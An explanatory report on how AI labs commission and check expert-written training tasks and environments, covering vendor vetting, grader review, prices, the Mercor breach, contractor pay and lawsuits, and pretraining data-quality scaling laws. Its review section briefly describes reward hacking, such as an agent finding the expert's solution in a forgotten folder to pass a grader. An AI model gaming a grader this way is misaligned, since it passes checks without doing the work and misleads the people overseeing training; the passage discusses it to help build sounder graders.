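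After choosing a vendor, the lab depends on it to vet the experts. The vendor needs to check both that a lawyer's degree is real and that the lawyer is the one doing the work. Forbes reports that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives of using stolen credentials to get past its identity checks and work for the company. Reviewers who see only the finished items might not notice an impostor whose work is sound. Checks of login locations and payment details, along with unannounced video calls, are more likely to expose one. The lab has reason to care even if the work is good, because whoever writes the tasks sees what the lab is trying to teach its model.

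### Producing the items

Engineers usually build the environment, while specialists design the tasks, write expected solutions and define what the grader should reward. Kourabi and Patel report that expert contracts typically last at least three months and can be full-time or part-time. OpenAI runs contractors' work through an internal platform called Feather.

Some contractors paste in a model's output instead of doing the work, so the lab pays a lawyer's rate for something it could have generated itself. The damage is worse if the model wrote the expected solution or the rubric, because the grader may reward the same mistakes that the lab hired a lawyer to correct. One neolab researcher asked Barber and Denain, "How do you make sure they're not just using LLMs?" Style is weak evidence, since lawyers also write formulaic prose. Better signs are a long memo finished in a few minutes, several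 contractors making the same unusual mistake, or a supposedly hard task that a current model passes almost every time.

Payment per task also rewards near-duplicates. An author can turn one negotiation into four by changing the parties' names, the fee and the state, so a lab that pays for 400 tasks may get only 100 different problems. Staff can find simple copies by removing names and numbers and comparing the remaining text. Disguised copies are harder to find, but staff can train a model on half of an author's tasks and check whether its pass rate rises far more on the other half than on similar tasks by other authors. Labs want tasks that share skills, but a set of tasks that all have the same solution is a problem.

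A lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that many sellers of website copies "vibe code a buggy website", meaning that they let a coding model build it with little checking. If the copy's save button does not work, the agent cannot complete a task that requires saving. Worse, the agent may learn to work around a fault that the real site does not have.

### Review, blind solving and model runs

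A reviewer first checks that the documents are complete and that the grader responds correctly. Coding offers a model for the grader check. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, which turns fixes from public code repositories into tasks and runs each repository's tests before and after the known fix. At least one test must fail beforehand, all the failing tests must pass afterwards, and the fix must not break any test that already passed. These and earlier filters reduced about 450,000 candidate changes to 21,336 tasks, just under 5%. For the contract order, a reviewer could test the grader in the same way by submitting the supplier's unchanged draft, which should fail, and then the expert's markup, which should pass.

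Those two submissions do not reveal every way to cheat. For example, the agent might find the expert's markup in a folder that someone forgot to delete. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader resistant to reward hacking.

Reviewers who have read the expected solution may also find it obvious. In a blind solve, a second expert attempts the task without seeing the solution, which tests whether the instructions are clear and whether the task can be done with the documents supplied. If each solve takes three hours at $100 an hour, checking all 400 tasks costs $120,000 in pay alone, or 30% of the order's price.

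The lab can save some of this money by running current models on the tasks first. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model's true pass rate is p and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model with a 2% pass rate on a task has about a 27% chance of failing all of 64 attempts and an 8% chance of failing all of 128. A lab that discarded every task without a success in 64 attempts would lose more than a quarter of the tasks that the model can pass 2% of the time. Blind solving is most useful for tasks with no successes, because it separates the very hard ones from the impossible ones. If a quarter of the 400 tasks fall into this group, solving only those costs $30,000. It is still worth blind solving a random sample of the others, since a model can pass a badly written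 task by luck.

The two results are most informative together. The table uses 64 attempts and the 70% ceiling mentioned above.

| Model's successes in 64 attempts | Second expert succeeds | Second expert fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | Probably sound but very hard; keep a limited number for later in training | Possibly impossible or ambiguous; repair or reject |
| 1 to 44 | Suitable for training if the successes are genuine | Compare the answers; the grader may be wrong or easy to exploit |
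| 45 or more | Too easy for this model | Suspect the grader before concluding that the model beat the expert |

These results go out of date. A task that was suitable when the lab wrote its specification may be too easy three months later if the lab has since trained a better model. The lab can reduce this risk by taking delivery in small batches and raising the required difficulty with each batch.

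### Acceptance, and the effect on the model

The contract must specify who pays for rejected tasks. If the lab pays for all 400 tasks and can use only 280, each usable task costs $1,429 instead of $1,000. If the vendor must replace the other 120, the price per usable task stays at $1,000, but the vendor has a reason to dispute every rejection. The two sides would usually disagree about whether a task that no model passes is hard or broken, so it helps to agree on a blind-solve rule in advance.

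A lab that checks only part of a delivery can miss faulty tasks. If 27 of the 400 tasks were faulty, a random check of 40 would find none of them about one time in twenty. If a rejected task has an unreliable grader but a good expert solution, the lab can keep the solution as a demonstration for SFT. Barber and Denain note that SFT needs only one good attempt, while RL needs a reliable grader and attempts that differ in score.

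Tasks can meet the specification and be accepted without improving the model. To find out whether they help, the lab can train two copies of the model, one with the new tasks and one without, and compare them on tasks by other authors. Small gains are hard to detect. On a test of 120 tasks with a pass rate near 14%, like the best result on Harvey's tasks, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. If the two scores vary independently, they must differ by nearly nine points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Repeated attempts and more test tasks reduce the uncertainty.

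They also add to the cost. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a seller of RL tasks, that labs spend about $2,400 on computing for each task in RL training. At that rate, training on the whole order would cost $960,000, more than twice the order's price. A lab will therefore often judge several orders together, which makes it hard to tell which vendor's work helped.

Vendors usually learn even less, and may not know whether a lab used their environment for RL or to generate successful attempts for SFT. One employee of an environment company said that requests for RL outnumber those for test questions by perhaps ten or twenty to one. A founder said that labs behind the frontier tend to be more interested in SFT because large-scale RL is difficult to run.

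### Prices and exclusivity

These are the prices that Barber and Denain report. The figure for website copies originally came from SemiAnalysis.

| Purchase | Price in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Contract with an environment company | Often six or seven figures a quarter; a neolab researcher had seen $300,000 to $500,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | Up to about $300,000 |
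| Most tasks | $200 to $2,000 each |
| Rare, especially complex software-engineering tasks | About $20,000 each |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

An environment's price is best judged by how much it adds to the cost of each task. A $300,000 copy of Slack with 300 tasks adds $1,000 per task, while a $20,000 website with 200 tasks adds $100. Coding environments often support just one task each, but they are relatively cheap to set up. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies, which implies several million dollars at the usual price. OpenAI pays for each copy once and can reuse it to train later models.

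The cheapest tasks may be poor value because each one also uses computing power. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues for this reason against paying much less than $500 per task, though Mechanize profits if labs agree.

Prices for the best coding tasks seem to have risen since. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (许) covers a later discussion in 2026, in which SemiAnalysis analysts said good software-engineering tasks were selling for more than $10,000 each. Interviewees had called $20,000 rare at the start of the year. Tasks may have become longer, so labs aren't necessarily paying more for the same work. The analysts also expected labs' data budgets to exceed $10 billion in 2026. That is somewhat more than vendors' revenues suggest, but a lab's budget can also cover its own data staff. Computing still costs far more. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected 2026 spending on research and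 development computing at about $19 billion.

Exclusivity can cost more than the data itself. If the non-exclusive price of a task is $1,000, demanding sole use raises the price of the 400-task order from $400,000 to between $1.6 million and $2 million. The higher price makes sense for the vendor, which gives up sales to perhaps three or four other labs. But the lab pays the additional $1.2 million to $1.6 million only to keep the tasks from rivals, not to make them better for training, and a rival can still commission similar tasks elsewhere. Even so, most of the environment companies that Kourabi and Patel describe sell under exclusive contracts.

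### Other ways to get the data

A lab could instead hire the lawyers itself. OpenAI is building an in-house team for human data, and xAI has recruited "AI tutors" since its launch. A founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently brought substantially more of this work in-house. Doing so lets labs avoid the vendor's margin, keep their priorities secret and use their own staff as experts, most obviously in AI research. But a lab saves less than the full margin, because it must now recruit, check and pay people itself, and find them other work when it no longer needs contract tasks. In-house teams therefore suit steady or sensitive work, and vendors are more useful when a lab suddenly needs experts from an unfamiliar profession.

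Ready-made datasets are faster still. Foody's company, Mercor, lists "off-the-shelf data" on its website alongside its custom work, and Prime Intellect runs a public hub for environments. A lab can inspect such a dataset and run its model on it before paying, and it pays much less for non-exclusive access. But the seller did not design the dataset around the weakness in the lab's model, and rivals may already have it. Labs can also use public repositories. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub to train its V3.2 model, according to Kourabi and Patel. Contract negotiation has no comparable public archive, because companies rarely publish their drafts and emails.

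Partnerships with software companies help when a model needs to operate a particular product. Barber and Denain mention Anthropic's work with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's work with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. The terms are not public, but Barber and Denain think these companies probably help create tasks or environments. A software company knows which unusual cases confuse its users, which an outsider copying the screen would have to guess. Some companies would rather keep agents out. Amazon blocks most agents from its site and sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping agent. Google has tightened its limits on scraping products such as Gmail, which makes them harder to copy.

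Company records would suit the contract order best, because a real negotiation includes contradictory emails and half-remembered promises that an author inventing a case tends to leave out. But a company may not want to help automate its own business, and its files contain its clients' secrets. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* (Zeff, 2025) reports that Foody gave Goldman Sachs as an example of such reluctance. Labs therefore hire former employees who know how the work is done. Mercor tells contractors not to upload their employers' documents, though Foody conceded that at its scale "there are things that happen". Real client names or a former employer's template in a supposedly invented contract would be a warning sign to the lab buying it.

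Some owners do sell access to their private data. Mercor advertised for start-up executives who could authorise access to a substantial codebase, and told Zeff that a few had accepted. Kourabi and Patel believe buyers are acquiring defunct start-ups for their private code. Code is especially convenient because it often comes with tests that can serve as graders. A contract archive shows what the parties signed, but an expert must still judge whether a more skilled negotiator would have got better terms.

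Data from a lab's own users costs little to collect and matches what people want from the model. Kourabi and Patel say this kind of data let Cursor and Windsurf, which make coding tools, train competitive models without a frontier lab's resources. They think Google could do the same with Docs and Sheets if it overcame internal politics. However, users must agree to this use of their work. Like other lay graders, they may also approve of advice that an expert would reject. And because users avoid tasks that a model does badly, the lab may get the least data on the tasks it most needs to improve.

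### Confidentiality and the Mercor breach

A vendor with several customers holds secrets from all of them. In 2026, a security breach at Mercor made this a practical concern for most of the leading labs.

The attack began with LiteLLM, an open-source library that many programmers use to connect their software to AI services. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that on 27 March the hacking group TeamPCP published two malicious versions of the library. The versions were available for about 40 minutes, but they collected passwords and access keys from computers that installed them. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reports that Mercor confirmed it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and said outside investigators were examining the breach.

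An extortion group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data and began to auction it. According to court filings and the hackers, the data includes 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. It may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people. Samples the group published appeared to contain internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the group's claims.

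The Next Web reports that the breach may have exposed how the labs select data, instruct labellers and plan training. A rival could learn more from those details than from a stolen set of tasks, because they would show what a lab intends to teach its next model. Reports that customers' datasets and project details had leaked were still unconfirmed in early April.

After the breach, Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI said it was investigating but kept its projects running. Anthropic made no public comment, and Google was reportedly assessing its exposure. By late April, contractors had filed at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data*. The contractors allege that the exposed material included facial biometrics and screenshots of their computers.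 Such data can help a vendor confirm who is working and whether they are pasting in a model's answers, but collecting more of it increases what a breach can expose.

A lab can limit what a vendor knows by keeping its environments and model outputs on its own systems and sending out only what experts need. It can also divide an order among several vendors so that no single breach reveals everything, but this gives hackers more companies to break into. Employees can also leak information. Scale's lawsuit against Mercor concerns documents that a departing employee allegedly took.

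Meta had still not resumed work with Mercor by late July, 茄子 reports. Leaving may have been easier for Meta than it would be for other labs, since it half owned Scale and had assigned some of its own engineers to labelling. Mercor's sales kept growing without Meta, and Foody did not mention the breach when he announced the company's new funding in November.

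## Are qualified experts hard to find, or hard to manage?

A vendor that delivers contract-law tasks late may have too few lawyers, or it may have enough but be unable to get consistent work from them. Higher pay addresses a shortage by bringing in more lawyers, but it does not clarify a vague specification or help a reviewer notice a faulty rubric.

### What experts earn

The rates that vendors advertise could suggest that qualified experts are scarce. In October 2026 recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, covers almost 4,000 roles that were open on 4 December 2026 with a stated hourly rate, and gives the median for each platform. The table shows the lowest and highest of those medians, the top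 rates from October, and what American employees in the same fields earn, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Field | Platform medians, December 2026 | Top advertised rate, October 2026 | Median US employee, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | $20 to $141 | $400 (civil rights) | About $73 |
| Software | $30 to $110 | $120 | About $64 |
| Physics | – | $170 (condensed matter) | About $80 |
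| Medicine and nursing | $37 to $180 | – | About $45 for nurses, at least $115 for physicians |
| Finance and accounting | $18 to $180 | – | About $39 for accountants |

Employees also get benefits, which add roughly 40% to wages in American private companies. A contractor therefore needs about $102 an hour to match the median lawyer's $73 an hour plus benefits. Surge's recruiting subsidiary was offering specialists $75 to $150 an hour in August, a range that includes that figure. Irregular work with no guaranteed hours would pay somewhat more even if lawyers were plentiful, so rates like these are weak evidence of a shortage.

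A rate of $400 is harder to explain that way. It is closer to what a lawyer charges a client, and a vendor would have little reason to offer it if cheaper lawyers could do the same work. The rate suggests that experienced people in a few specialities are hard to get, though "up to $400" may apply to very few hours of work.

The low rates in the table are partly due to platforms that hire in poorer countries, but rates also differ widely for roles open to US residents. For such roles in law, medicine and finance combined, Surge advertised a median of $300 an hour, while Volga Partners, a smaller platform, advertised a median of $24. Some of Volga's jobs may be simpler, and some may stay unfilled, since the advertised rate is only what a vendor hopes to pay. But a vendor could hardly hope to pay $24 an hour if professionals of every kind were scarce.

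### How many people are at work

The largest figures vendors report are for registered people. The Verge's late-2025 feature *Feeding the machine* puts Handshake's network at 20 million students and alumni, and Scale claims more than 700,000 graduates. Many of these people have never done AI training work, and most lack the expertise to review a services agreement.

Far fewer people work at any one time. In late 2025 Mercor was managing about 30,000 contractors and paying them a total of about $1.5 million a day, according to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*. That is $50 per contractor per day. Foody had said that Mercor's average rate was $95 an hour, so the average contractor was working about half an hour a day, or less than four hours a week. Together, the 30,000 contractors did about as much work as 2,800 full-time workers. If the true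 average was only $30 an hour, the rate Foody said rivals pay, they did as much as fewer than 9,000 full-time workers.

The United States alone has more than a million lawyers, so the leading vendor's demand for labour is small compared with the supply of professionals. Many professionals also have reason to want the work. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees with side jobs and recent graduates with advanced degrees who cannot find anything better. This supply depends partly on a weak job market and could shrink if hiring recovered.

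The pool of qualified experts also shrinks as models improve. Labs often want only tasks that their current model fails, and writing those takes more expertise as the model gets better. One contractor with a master's degree in linguistics told a journalist that he used to submit three or four rubrics a week. By late 2025 he could barely manage one, because the models could find the right papers on any obscure theory or language he chose. The project ended soon after. In fields where models are already strong, the number of people who can still teach them something may be much smaller than the number with degrees.

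### Rises and cuts

Most of the apparent rise in pay comes from labs buying more specialist work and less of the cheaper generalist work. *Feeding the machine* reports that Surge was known for paying well when it paid around $30 an hour. Its newer rates are for lawyers and doctors, so they do not show that anyone got a raise. In September 2025 xAI dismissed more than 500 data labellers as it shifted towards better-paid specialists, and Scale cut a team of generalist contractors the following month.

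In the clearest documented case of pay changing for the same work, Mercor cut the hourly rate by 24%. *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) gives 11 November 2025 as the date Mercor ended Musen, a project for Meta that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. Contractors had earned $21 an hour for tasks that included comparing models' answers. Mercor then offered them a project called Nova at $16 an hour. One contractor who joined Nova told Business Insider that the tasks were the same, and that workers had wanted to boycott the project but could not afford to.

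Mercor evidently had more willing people than it needed for general work of this kind, since it cut contractors' pay by a quarter and expected them to return. The new rate was below California's minimum wage of $16.50, which does not cover independent contractors. Mercor's email presented the lower rate as a trade-off for steadier work. The company called the reported information "inaccurate" without saying which part, and said it tells contractors from the start that projects are temporary.

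Musen is poor evidence about specialists because few of its tasks required a professional. Moneywise's *Workers are treated like cattle* reports that Mercor was advertising $75 to $150 an hour for writing experts at about the same time as some generalists were earning $16.

### The work of checking

One founder of an environment company told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the main bottleneck was keeping up quality while growing. Another said the only limit on the company's earnings was how many tasks it could make at the quality customers required. Sellers have a reason to emphasise quality control, since it helps justify their margins. But a researcher at a neolab, which buys environments, also said it was hard to find people to oversee the work and keep contractors motivated.

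Handshake's experience supports the view that qualified experts are harder to manage than to find. Its chief executive said in late 2025 that the company had more orders than it could meet, even though it already had millions of graduates on its site. It lacked enough staff of its own. The AI business had grown from three to 150 employees in five months and was running out of desks.

A simple calculation shows how the checking grows. Suppose a lab orders 1,000 tasks, each of which takes four hours to write and one hour to review, and reviewers send 30% back. If every returned task passes on the second attempt, the reviewers need 1,000 + 300 = 1,300 hours. If 30% fail again in each round, the total for N tasks with review time t and return rate r is

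N × t / (1 − r) = 1,000 × 1 / 0.7 ≈ 1,429 hours

Three full-time reviewers could do this in a quarter, so review would not be a bottleneck at this scale. But *Feeding the machine* reports that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. An order of 100,000 tasks would need about 143,000 reviewer hours, or 275 full-time reviewers for a quarter. If the vendor hired writers in a hurry and the return rate rose to 50%, it would need 385 reviewers for the same number of tasks.

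Part-time work makes this harder, because each finished task requires more management when experts work fewer hours. Writing 100,000 tasks takes 400,000 hours before any rework. About 770 full-time writers could do that in a quarter, but it would take more than 8,000 if they worked as little as Mercor's average contractor did. Each writer has to learn the lab's specification. If that takes five hours each, the part-time writers need about 42,000 hours of learning instead of 4,000, and someone has to answer questions from more than 8,000 people.

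Reviewers also miss faulty tasks. If they catch 80% of them and return 30 of every 100 tasks, then 37.5 were faulty and 7.5 got through, so about 11% of the 70 accepted tasks are faulty. A second reviewer would catch most of these if the two reviewers made unrelated mistakes, but not if both had misread the same instruction.

This makes a good reviewer more valuable than another writer. The people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted task creators who knew the field, were good at prompting and had a sense of how customers use the product. One suggested that a very heavy user of a coding agent might be a better judge of what models can do than an AI researcher. A reviewer of contract tasks needs these skills and enough standing as a lawyer to tell another lawyer that a rubric is wrong. Such people may be scarce. If so, part of the management problem is also a hiring problem, but selecting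 for law degrees will not solve it.

### When experts disagree

A reviewer who rejects a task may have found a mistake or may have a different opinion. Vendors can measure how often people disagree by giving two of them the same items.

Simple percentages are easy to misread. Suppose two lawyers check whether each of 100 answers meets a criterion. Each passes 90, and they agree on 90 answers, of which they both pass 85 and both fail five. If they had handed out the same numbers of passes and failures at random, they would have agreed 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far they improve on that:

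κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 ≈ 0.44

If each lawyer had passed only half the answers, chance agreement would be 50% and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. The lower value is a useful warning because both lawyers failed only five of the 15 answers that at least one of them failed. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors gives a kappa of about 0.45, assuming 50% chance agreement when choosing between two answers.

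Neither measure shows who is right, and people who share a misconception will agree closely. People can also disagree without anyone being wrong. For example, whether the clinics should accept a three-month termination fee depends on how badly they want the software, so a better criterion would allow both answers.

When the question does have a right answer, a vendor can collect several labels and combine them. Majority vote works badly if reliability varies a lot. If one expert is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and two other people guess, the majority is right only 70% of the time, so the vendor would do better to ignore the guessers. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 comes close to doing that. It estimates the true labels, uses them to estimate each person's errors, then recalculates the labels with more weight on reliable people, and repeats. But it needs several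 labels for each item, which is expensive when experts do the labeling.

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, estimate reliability while they fine-tune the language model, and can do so with one label per item. For a question with K possible labels, they assume that annotator i gives label y with probability

βᵢ P(y) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

P(y) is the probability the model assigns to the label. βᵢ is the annotator's reliability, from 0 for pure guessing to 1 for an expert. Training adjusts the model and the reliabilities together. An annotator whose labels fit the patterns in everyone's work gets a higher βᵢ, and the model then learns more from that person's labels.

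The effect is greatest for surprising labels. Suppose the model gives a label on a yes-or-no question a probability of 5%. If the label comes from an annotator with a β of 0.9, it moves the model 47% as strongly as in ordinary fine-tuning. If β is 0.1, the figure is about 1%, because guessing explains the label well enough.

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on real labels from crowd workers. In one dataset, WikiAttack, workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. With one label per comment, the team's method raised a 250-million-parameter model's accuracy from 84.7% to 92.4%. With all labels kept, accuracy reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for Dawid and Skene's method and 84.9% for majority vote. Training on the correct labels gave 96.3%. Across three datasets with annotators of mixed quality, the team's method outperformed the alternatives in all 12 comparisons,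 beating the best alternative by an average of 2.9 points.

A vendor would probably see smaller gains than these. The researchers built each training set from the best and worst annotators, leaving out the middle, and a vendor that vets its experts should have fewer very unreliable ones. On GoEmotions, whose 82 trained raters were about equally reliable, the method made almost no difference. Reliability weights also cannot correct a mistake that most raters share, such as missing American sarcasm.

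The estimates are also too rough to use in deciding whom to dismiss. On questions with more than two options, estimates for annotators with a true reliability of 0.9 ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, but on one set of two-option questions the estimate was 0.28. The method also needs a fixed list of labels. A vendor could use it to combine lawyers' verdicts on whether a clause is enforceable, but someone would still have to read two lawyers' rubrics to judge which is better.

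### Monitoring, interruptions and lawsuits

Vendors try to supervise thousands of part-time contractors with software. Mercor has used Insightful, a program that records activity on a contractor's computer, both to verify hours and to catch people who let a chatbot do the work. A former Goldman Sachs employee alleges in a suit filed in April 2026 that Insightful captured his use of his bank account and health-insurance portals, according to Law in Action. Mercor told the Wall Street Journal that it complies with the law and "strongly" disputes the "speculative claims", according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach*.

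Monitoring can lower quality if managers combine it with unrealistic targets. One retail specialist told a journalist that her target for a task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She turned off the tracker and asked chatbots to help her write the task, which the tracker was meant to prevent. Another contractor turned it off and worked unpaid whenever he went over the target, so his manager would have seen a shorter time than the task took and might have kept the target too low.

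Projects stop suddenly partly because of how labs buy data. A lab may train on one batch before deciding whether to order another, while the experts wait. If the project ends, the vendor loses people who have learned the specification. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and an advocacy group, lists waiting for work, unpaid training and unclear evaluation standards among data workers' complaints. Unclear standards also hurt data quality, since contractors cannot meet a standard that nobody has explained to them.

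A plaintiff in the same suit against Mercor alleges that reviewers encouraged contractors to use real data from their firms as long as they redacted or slightly changed it, and criticised her work as short and vague when she protected confidential details. If this is true, reviewers were rewarding realism over compliance with the company's own rule against uploading employers' documents.

Vendors can start and stop projects this easily because they treat the experts as independent contractors, a classification that several lawsuits challenge. California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves that it does not control how the worker does the job, that the work falls outside its usual business, and that the worker runs an independent business doing the same kind of work. Employees are entitled to minimum wage, overtime and reimbursed expenses.

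Scale has agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle one such case, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in similar disputes. The plaintiff, Steve McKinney, alleged that Scale took periodic screenshots, docked pay when tasks ran over its estimates and moved people to lower-paying projects without notice. The settlement covers people who did this work while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026, and a court has given it preliminary approval. Scale denies liability, and the settlement doesn't resolve whether its contractors were employees. The payment is about 1.4% of Scale's 2024 revenue.

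Clarkson Law Firm says in *AI Taskers and Trainers* that it filed a similar suit against Surge in May 2025 over unpaid wages, overtime and training time. It reports no ruling or settlement. Moneywise mentions open cases that accuse Mercor of controlling contractors as an employer would. Gazetteer SF reports that the US Labor Department dropped an investigation of Scale in May 2025, on the same day that a former worker sued the company. She said she had done similar work as a contractor, an hourly employee and a salaried employee.

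Detailed instructions, deadlines and monitoring help vendors make 8,000 people's work consistent, but in California they are also evidence that those people are employees. A vendor can supervise less and accept more variation, or hire the experts as employees and pay for the hours they spend learning the specification. Employment would cost more per hour, but it would give the vendor a reason to keep the same experts and give them more than four hours of work a week.

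## Does quality or volume limit pretraining?

Pretraining uses far too much text for people to check by hand. An expert reading 20,000 tokens an hour, a normal speed, would need 1.65 billion hours to read the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for one of its V4 models. At $100 an hour, that would cost $165 billion, many times what labs pay all data vendors together. Developers therefore leave the choice of pretraining text almost entirely to software. A web page counts as high quality if it passes a set of rules or gets a high score from a small program, and usually no expert, such as a lawyer or doctor, has looked at it.

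A lab can still choose between spending on more text and on better selection. Researchers compare the two by how much each lowers the model's loss.

### The standard scaling law

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it did not see in training. Suppose a contract reads "governed by the laws of Delaware" and the model gives "Delaware" a probability of 0.2. The loss on that token is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average loss over all tokens in a test set.

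In 2022 researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula for this loss to more than 400 models. It is known as the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term shrinks as the model grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, since no model can predict every word. One published fit has A = 406.4, B = 410.7, E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

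With these constants, a trillion-parameter model trained on 20 trillion tokens has a size term of 0.034 and a data term of 0.078. Training takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOPs), so doubling either the parameters (N) or the tokens (D) doubles the computing. Doubling the tokens would lower the loss by 0.014, compared with 0.007 for doubling the parameters, so on these figures a lab would gain more from extra text than from a bigger model. The estimate is rough, because the largest model in the original study had only 16 billion parameters. It also assumes that the second 20 trillion tokens are as good as the first.

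### Adding quality to the law

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, drop that assumption by adding a quality term:

L(N, D, Q) = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

Q is greater than 0 and at most 1, and at Q = 1 the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. The new exponent γ sets how sharply the loss rises as quality falls.

The formula gives an exchange rate between quality and volume. Suppose D tokens of quality Q produce the same loss as D′ clean tokens in a model of the same size. The size term and E are then equal on both sides and cancel, which leaves

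B/D′^β = B/(D^β Q^γ)

and therefore

D′ = D · Q^(γ/β)

To estimate the exponents, Subramanyam and colleagues started with cleaned web text, which they treated as having a quality (Q) of 1. They then replaced half the tokens in a chosen share of the samples with random ones. They defined Q as the share of samples left intact, so damaging 25% of them gave a Q of 0.75. They tested seven values of Q from 0.5 to 1 on datasets of 0.1, 1 and 10 billion tokens, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 63 runs.

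The best fit had β ≈ 0.396 and γ ≈ 0.401, so γ/β is about 1.01. Ten billion tokens of quality 0.75 are then worth

10 billion × 0.75^1.01 ≈ 7.5 billion clean tokens

To match 10 billion clean tokens, a developer would need about 13.4 billion tokens of the damaged mixture.

Subramanyam and colleagues conclude from the low value of γ that models are robust to moderate damage. This is true of the loss, since with 10 billion tokens, damaging half the samples raises the predicted loss only from about 3.60 to 3.65. But the amount of data wasted depends on γ/β rather than on γ alone, and a ratio near 1 means that each damaged sample added almost nothing, even though half its tokens were intact. Removing those samples with a perfect filter would barely change the loss, but training on the remaining 7.5 billion tokens would take a quarter less computing.

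Damaging samples also raises the loss more when data is scarce. With only 0.1 billion tokens, damaging half the samples raises it from about 4.42 to 4.73.

The same team ran a second set of experiments on English-to-German translation, blanking out half the tokens in each damaged sample instead of replacing them with random ones. There γ/β was about 0.69, so a dataset of quality 0.75 was as useful as a clean one 82% of its size. Blanks may do less harm because they do not mislead a model the way random words can. The amount of extra data needed to offset lower quality therefore depends on the kind of damage, and neither kind closely resembles the advertising and spam common on the web. The experiments also used only one model size per task, so they do not test whether bad text harms larger models less.

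A single number for quality also leaves out most of what matters to a buyer of expert data. A collection of only correctly typed non-disclosure agreements would have a Q of 1 in these experiments. Subramanyam and colleagues propose a broader definition, Q = e^(−Δ), where Δ is the sum of noise, poor coverage, repetition and generated text, but their experiments varied only noise.

### How much text exists

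How much volume better quality can replace matters more if text is running out. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI forecast that developers would use up the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites that work for a stock of 200 to 500 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would be 7% to 17% of that stock.

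How soon a lab runs out depends on how much of that text it is willing to use. Most web text for pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. DCLM-Pool, a research collection, contains 240 trillion tokens from the archive's pages up to 2022. Mohri and colleagues applied five common filters to a random sample of it. The table uses the shares they kept to estimate how many tokens would remain in the full pool, and shows how many times a developer would have to repeat them to train on 33 trillion tokens.

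| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left from 240 trillion | Passes needed for 33 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 240 trillion | Less than one |
| Page contains at least two very common English words | 50.4% | 121 trillion | Less than one |
| Page does not repeat itself much | 45.3% | 109 trillion | Less than one |
| Page is in English | 28.2% | 68 trillion | Less than one |
| RefinedWeb (all of the above and similar rules) | 13% | 31 trillion | About one |
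| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 5 trillion | About seven |

The published DCLM-Baseline dataset is even smaller, at 3.8 trillion tokens, probably in part because a larger collection contains more duplicates. A common rule of thumb from the Chinchilla work is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, or 20 trillion tokens for a trillion-parameter model. Even four passes through DCLM-Baseline would provide only about 15 trillion. By that standard, the best public web text ran out some time ago, although most of the raw web remains unused.

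Closed labs may be nearer the limit than DeepSeek. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, mention in passing frontier models trained on hundreds of trillions of tokens, which would be about the size of the whole stock. They give no source for the figure, and it could include repeated and generated text. They also point out that curating a fixed supply can only help so much, so pretraining progress could stall if generated text adds little. They have no particular reason to expect this, but they did not test it.

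### Filtering by classifier

DCLM-Baseline's last step uses a classifier, a small program that learns to tell good pages from ordinary ones by their words and short phrases. It needs little enough compute to run on trillions of tokens. FineWeb-Edu, another public dataset, selects educational text. Its developers had a language model grade a sample of pages for educational value, then trained a classifier to predict those grades and ran it on the rest.

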